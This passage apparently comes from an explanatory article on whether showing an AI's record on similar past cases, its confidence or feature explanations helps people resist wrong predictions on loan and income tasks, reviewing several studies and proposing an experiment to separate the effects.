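The feature-based displays also gave participants a reason to doubt some predictions, because they showed when the scores were close. Scores were close for 41 of the 78 wrong predictions, more than were shown with two examples the AI had got wrong, but they were also close for 23 right predictions. Participants seldom noticed close scores, and they resisted wrong advice about equally often whether or not the scores were close. To notice, they had to add up bars or compare shades of red and blue, whereas two wrong predictions were easy to see when printed beside the right answers.

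These counts come from 26 people who judged cases from a shared bank. Several people may have judged the same case, so the 23 warnings may represent fewer than 23 separate cases.

### When the record and the outcome coincide

The pattern suggests that the record did most of the work, but the cases could have produced it as well. Suppose the model rejects the applicant, and the officer looks at one neighbour:

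| Model's decision on the neighbour | Neighbour's outcome | AI's record | What the outcome suggests about the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| reject | defaulted | right | she may default |
| reject | repaid | wrong | she may repay |
| approve | repaid | right | she may repay |
| approve | defaulted | wrong | she may default |

In the first two rows, the record and the outcome lead to the same conclusion. An officer who doubts the rejection because the model misjudged Borrower A will make the same decision as one who doubts it because Borrower A repaid. The record and the outcome lead to different conclusions only in the last two rows, where the model gave the neighbour and the applicant different predictions. Similar people usually get the same prediction, so most double errors on the income task probably also showed two people whose real incomes contradicted the AI's advice.

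The recordings and interviews contain evidence for both accounts. When the AI had been wrong about both neighbours, most participants whose first answer was correct were eager to discredit its prediction. When it had been wrong about only one, they compared the cases more carefully. One participant, reasoning from the cases, told Chen and colleagues that the neighbours' correct answers were more trustworthy than the AI's predictions.

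An earlier negative result fits somewhat better with the idea that examples help by showing where the AI has erred. In Wang and Yin's study, examples had no advantage over feature contributions. Chen and colleagues point out that these examples included only cases the model had got right, one from the predicted class and one from another class. Participants therefore had real cases to reason from but could never see the AI make a mistake. However, choosing examples this way may also have produced less similar cases, which would have been harder to reason from.

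### What two neighbours can reveal about accuracy

Two cases make a very small record. If the AI is right about a share q of the cases in some neighbourhood, and two neighbours are a random draw from it, then

chance that the AI is wrong about both = (1 − q)²

chance that the AI is right about both = q²

Where the AI is right 90% of the time, it will be wrong about both neighbours in 1% of draws and right about both in 81%. Where it does no better than a coin toss, each result has a 25% chance. A double error is 25 times as likely where the AI is at chance as where it is 90% accurate, so it deserves attention. Two correct predictions are only about three times as likely where the AI is 90% accurate, so they offer weak reassurance. The counts roughly follow this pattern. Double errors were a rare but reliable warning, and most wrong advice came without one.

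A record with more neighbours would give a more precise estimate of the AI's accuracy. The standard error of the estimate is √(q(1 − q)/n), where q is the true accuracy and n is the number of neighbours. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error is 28 percentage points for two neighbours, 9 for twenty and 3 for two hundred. But the two-hundredth neighbour may resemble the applicant very little, and nobody can read two hundred files, so a record of that size has to be summarised as a number.

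### The record without the cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article about AI advice for physicians, reports that telling 272 people an AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but telling them its accuracy on similar past cases did. The participants were US adults recruited online, not physicians, and they judged whether people in California earned more than $80,000. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues first published the experiment in *Beyond Predictions* (2025).

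The AI was a random forest that was right about 80% of new cases. To find out where it tended to fail, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict whether the forest would be right or wrong about a person. Each end point of the tree defined a group of similar people. Participants saw the forest's accuracy for the group, for example 82.5%, but none of the people in it. With 259 end points and almost 200,000 people, the average group was far larger than two neighbours. The tree was correct only 66% of the time on a sample where guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

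Participants practised on 10 cases and then judged 40, of which the AI got 32 right. They learned the correct answer after every decision.

| Information shown | Average right answers out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No AI | 31.2 |
| AI's advice only | 31.6 |
| Advice and overall accuracy (80%) | 31.8 |
| Advice, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 32.6 |
| Advice and AI's confidence in it | 33.0 |

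Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. For the local record, the important comparison is with advice alone. Adding the local record to the advice produced one more right answer in 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance given the published margins of error. The group shown the AI's confidence did at least as well as the group shown the local record, a result that the abstract of *Beyond Confidence Scores* leaves out. Feedback may also explain why overall accuracy made so little difference, since everyone could see the AI make about one mistake in five.

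A separate analysis shows when people followed the advice. For half of the AI's errors, the researchers had chosen cases where the local record and the confidence score were both misleadingly high. For the other half, both were low enough to serve as a warning. The table gives the odds of following the AI as a multiple of the odds with advice alone:

| Added information | Right advice | Wrong advice, misleadingly high figure | Wrong advice, low figure |
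|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 2.23 | 1.88 | 0.55 |
| AI's confidence | 2.06 | 2.79 | 0.61 |

People clearly responded to a local record without seeing any cases. A low figure made them less likely to follow wrong advice, and a high figure made them more likely to follow it. These effects roughly cancelled out across all the errors. The clearest benefit was that people followed correct advice more often. In the think-aloud study, by contrast, the effects of neighbours and feature scores differed mainly when the advice was wrong.

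*Beyond Confidence Scores* describes the local record as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. In the original data, people were more likely to follow these errors when they saw the local record than when they saw advice alone. They were less likely to follow them with the local record than with the confidence score, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Participants who saw the local record did not report understanding the AI any better. Behzad and colleagues infer that people learn when to trust an AI through exposure rather than explanation, but every group had the same amount of practice and feedback, so the experiment did not test exposure. They suggest that a larger sample and more detailed questions might have revealed differences in understanding.

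The study also shows why the source of a record matters. The forest was right about 90% of the people in its training data but only 80% of new ones, because a model usually does better on cases it has learned from. The neighbours in the think-aloud study came from the training data, and a record built that way makes the AI look more accurate than it is on new cases. A lender would get a fairer record from borrowers the model had never seen.

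None of this shows that physicians would respond the same way to a local record. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to rate their trust in 16 imagined clinical systems. Stated accuracy had a small effect (0.10), versus 0.71 for a familiar interface and 0.64 for agreement among colleagues. This fits the weak effect of overall accuracy on the income task, but the study measured trust rather than decisions.

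### Is the AI's confidence enough?

If the AI's record on similar cases helps because it shows which predictions are doubtful, showing the AI's confidence might help in the same way. In a random forest, the two are closely related. Each tree groups the new case with training cases and estimates the probability of each answer from their outcomes. The forest's confidence averages these estimates across all its trees, so it already summarises the outcomes of cases that the model treats as similar.

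People do respond to confidence. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) combined data from 242 participants in their loan experiment and a similar one on job applicants. They compared feature-based explanations with rules and other summaries of the model, but not with examples. High confidence multiplied the odds of a right decision by 2.83, while feature-based explanations multiplied them by 1.46.

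But this analysis covered only the 1,066 decisions where the AI was right, so deciding correctly meant following the advice. It shows that confidence persuades people, but it can't show whether confidence helps them catch errors. The evidence on errors comes from 133 decisions in which the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. Feature-based explanations seemed to reduce overreliance among people who like effortful thinking less and increase it among those who like it more (p = 0.041). The sizes of these effects are unclear because the text gives overreliance rates of 11% to 28%, whereas the published coefficients imply 62% to 81% on the hiring task. If the higher figures are right, people usually followed wrong advice even when the AI displayed low confidence.

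A confidence score can also be badly calibrated, so an AI that is "90% sure" may be right far less often. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, note that few studies have examined how people respond to well-calibrated and badly calibrated scores. A local record compares the AI's past predictions on similar cases with the real outcomes, so it can reveal overconfidence that the score does not show. This works only if there are many similar cases and they were not used to train the model.

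### Evidence without verification

Similar examples are a good test of Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. The theory draws on research into how groups solve problems. When a group works on a maths puzzle, one member with the right answer can convince the rest, because the others can see that it is correct.

Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree. In their maze example, a highlighted path that covers 90% of the way out would still save the user most of the work. A path that runs through a wall shows that the AI's explanation is wrong, but not that the maze has no exit. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the AI's choice hardly helps, because the user also needs the shortest paths to the other two. Answers that depend partly on chance are the hardest to verify. For example, two borrowers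 may have identical files, yet one repays and the other defaults.

A loan decision is close to that end, but neighbours can still change how likely an error seems. Suppose that an AI is right 80% of the time and the rates from the think-aloud study carry over. Before an officer looks at the neighbours, the chance of an error is 20%. It falls to 13% if the AI was right about both neighbours, stays at 20% if it was wrong about one, and becomes very high if it was wrong about both. In the study's 130 showings of right predictions, the AI was never wrong about both neighbours. If those showings were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, which would put the chance of an error at 76% when the AI was wrong about both.

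Under the strict version of the theory, similar examples cannot help in this way. Fok and Weld allow that an explanation can sometimes improve decisions by revealing a serious flaw, and they cite the study by Chen and colleagues as an example. They expect such cases to be rare, for two reasons. An AI often makes mistakes for believable reasons, so nothing looks wrong, as in the 33 showings where the AI was right about both neighbours but wrong about the case. It can also be right despite a flawed explanation, and people may then reject good advice, as some did after seeing a single error.

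They add that someone who spots a flaw still has to solve the problem from scratch. Neighbours make this easier because their real outcomes suggest an alternative answer, which a record of the AI's errors alone does not. This difference doesn't matter on a yes-or-no question, where rejecting one answer leaves only the other. But with five professions to choose from, a warning that the AI is unreliable leaves four possibilities, while two neighbours who are both professors suggest one of them.

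The exception makes the theory more accurate but harder to test, because if a strong warning counts as partial verification, almost any helpful explanation can be said to verify something. The narrower claim, that explanations seldom help when they only describe how the model reached its answer, is easier to test and fits the feature-score results in the think-aloud study. It has already influenced design in medicine, where *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) proposed a new technique because heat maps and Shapley values do not let physicians verify the AI's predictions.

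### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

To find out whether the cases or the record do the work, researchers would need to vary them independently. Four groups would get the same advice on the same loans:

| Group sees the advice and | If the record does the work | If the cases do the work |
|---|---|---|
| nothing else | no gain | no gain |
| two neighbours with their outcomes | little gain | full gain |
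| "The AI was wrong about both of the two most similar borrowers" (or one, or neither) | full gain | little gain |
| two neighbours with their outcomes and the AI's predictions | full gain | full gain |

If the last group did better than both the second and the third, each part would contribute something. This is plausible because, in the recordings, people who overturned their own wrong answers first checked that the neighbours resembled the case. An officer given only a sentence about "the two most similar borrowers" would have to take that resemblance on trust.

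The experiment also needs enough neighbours whose predictions differ from the applicant's. If the AI gives the applicant and both neighbours the same prediction, the second group can work out the AI's record from the outcomes alone. Suppose instead that the AI rejects the applicant but approved two similar borrowers who then defaulted. An officer who relies on the AI's record should doubt the rejection because the AI was wrong both times, while one who reasons from the borrowers' outcomes should accept it.

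The neighbours should come from outside the training data. Participants should give a first answer before seeing any advice, so that researchers can tell who corrected a mistake and who kept an answer that was already right. A fifth group could see the AI's accuracy on a few hundred similar borrowers, to test whether this works better than showing its accuracy on only two.

The experiment would have to be much larger than the think-aloud study, which had 78 decisions with wrong advice for each format. It would need about 385 such decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in how often people resist wrong advice. If each person saw eight errors, that would mean at least 48 people per group, and more in practice, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

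Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Behzad and colleagues tested a record without cases, and Chen and colleagues tested neighbours shown with both outcomes and predictions. Neither study randomly assigned people to all four displays.
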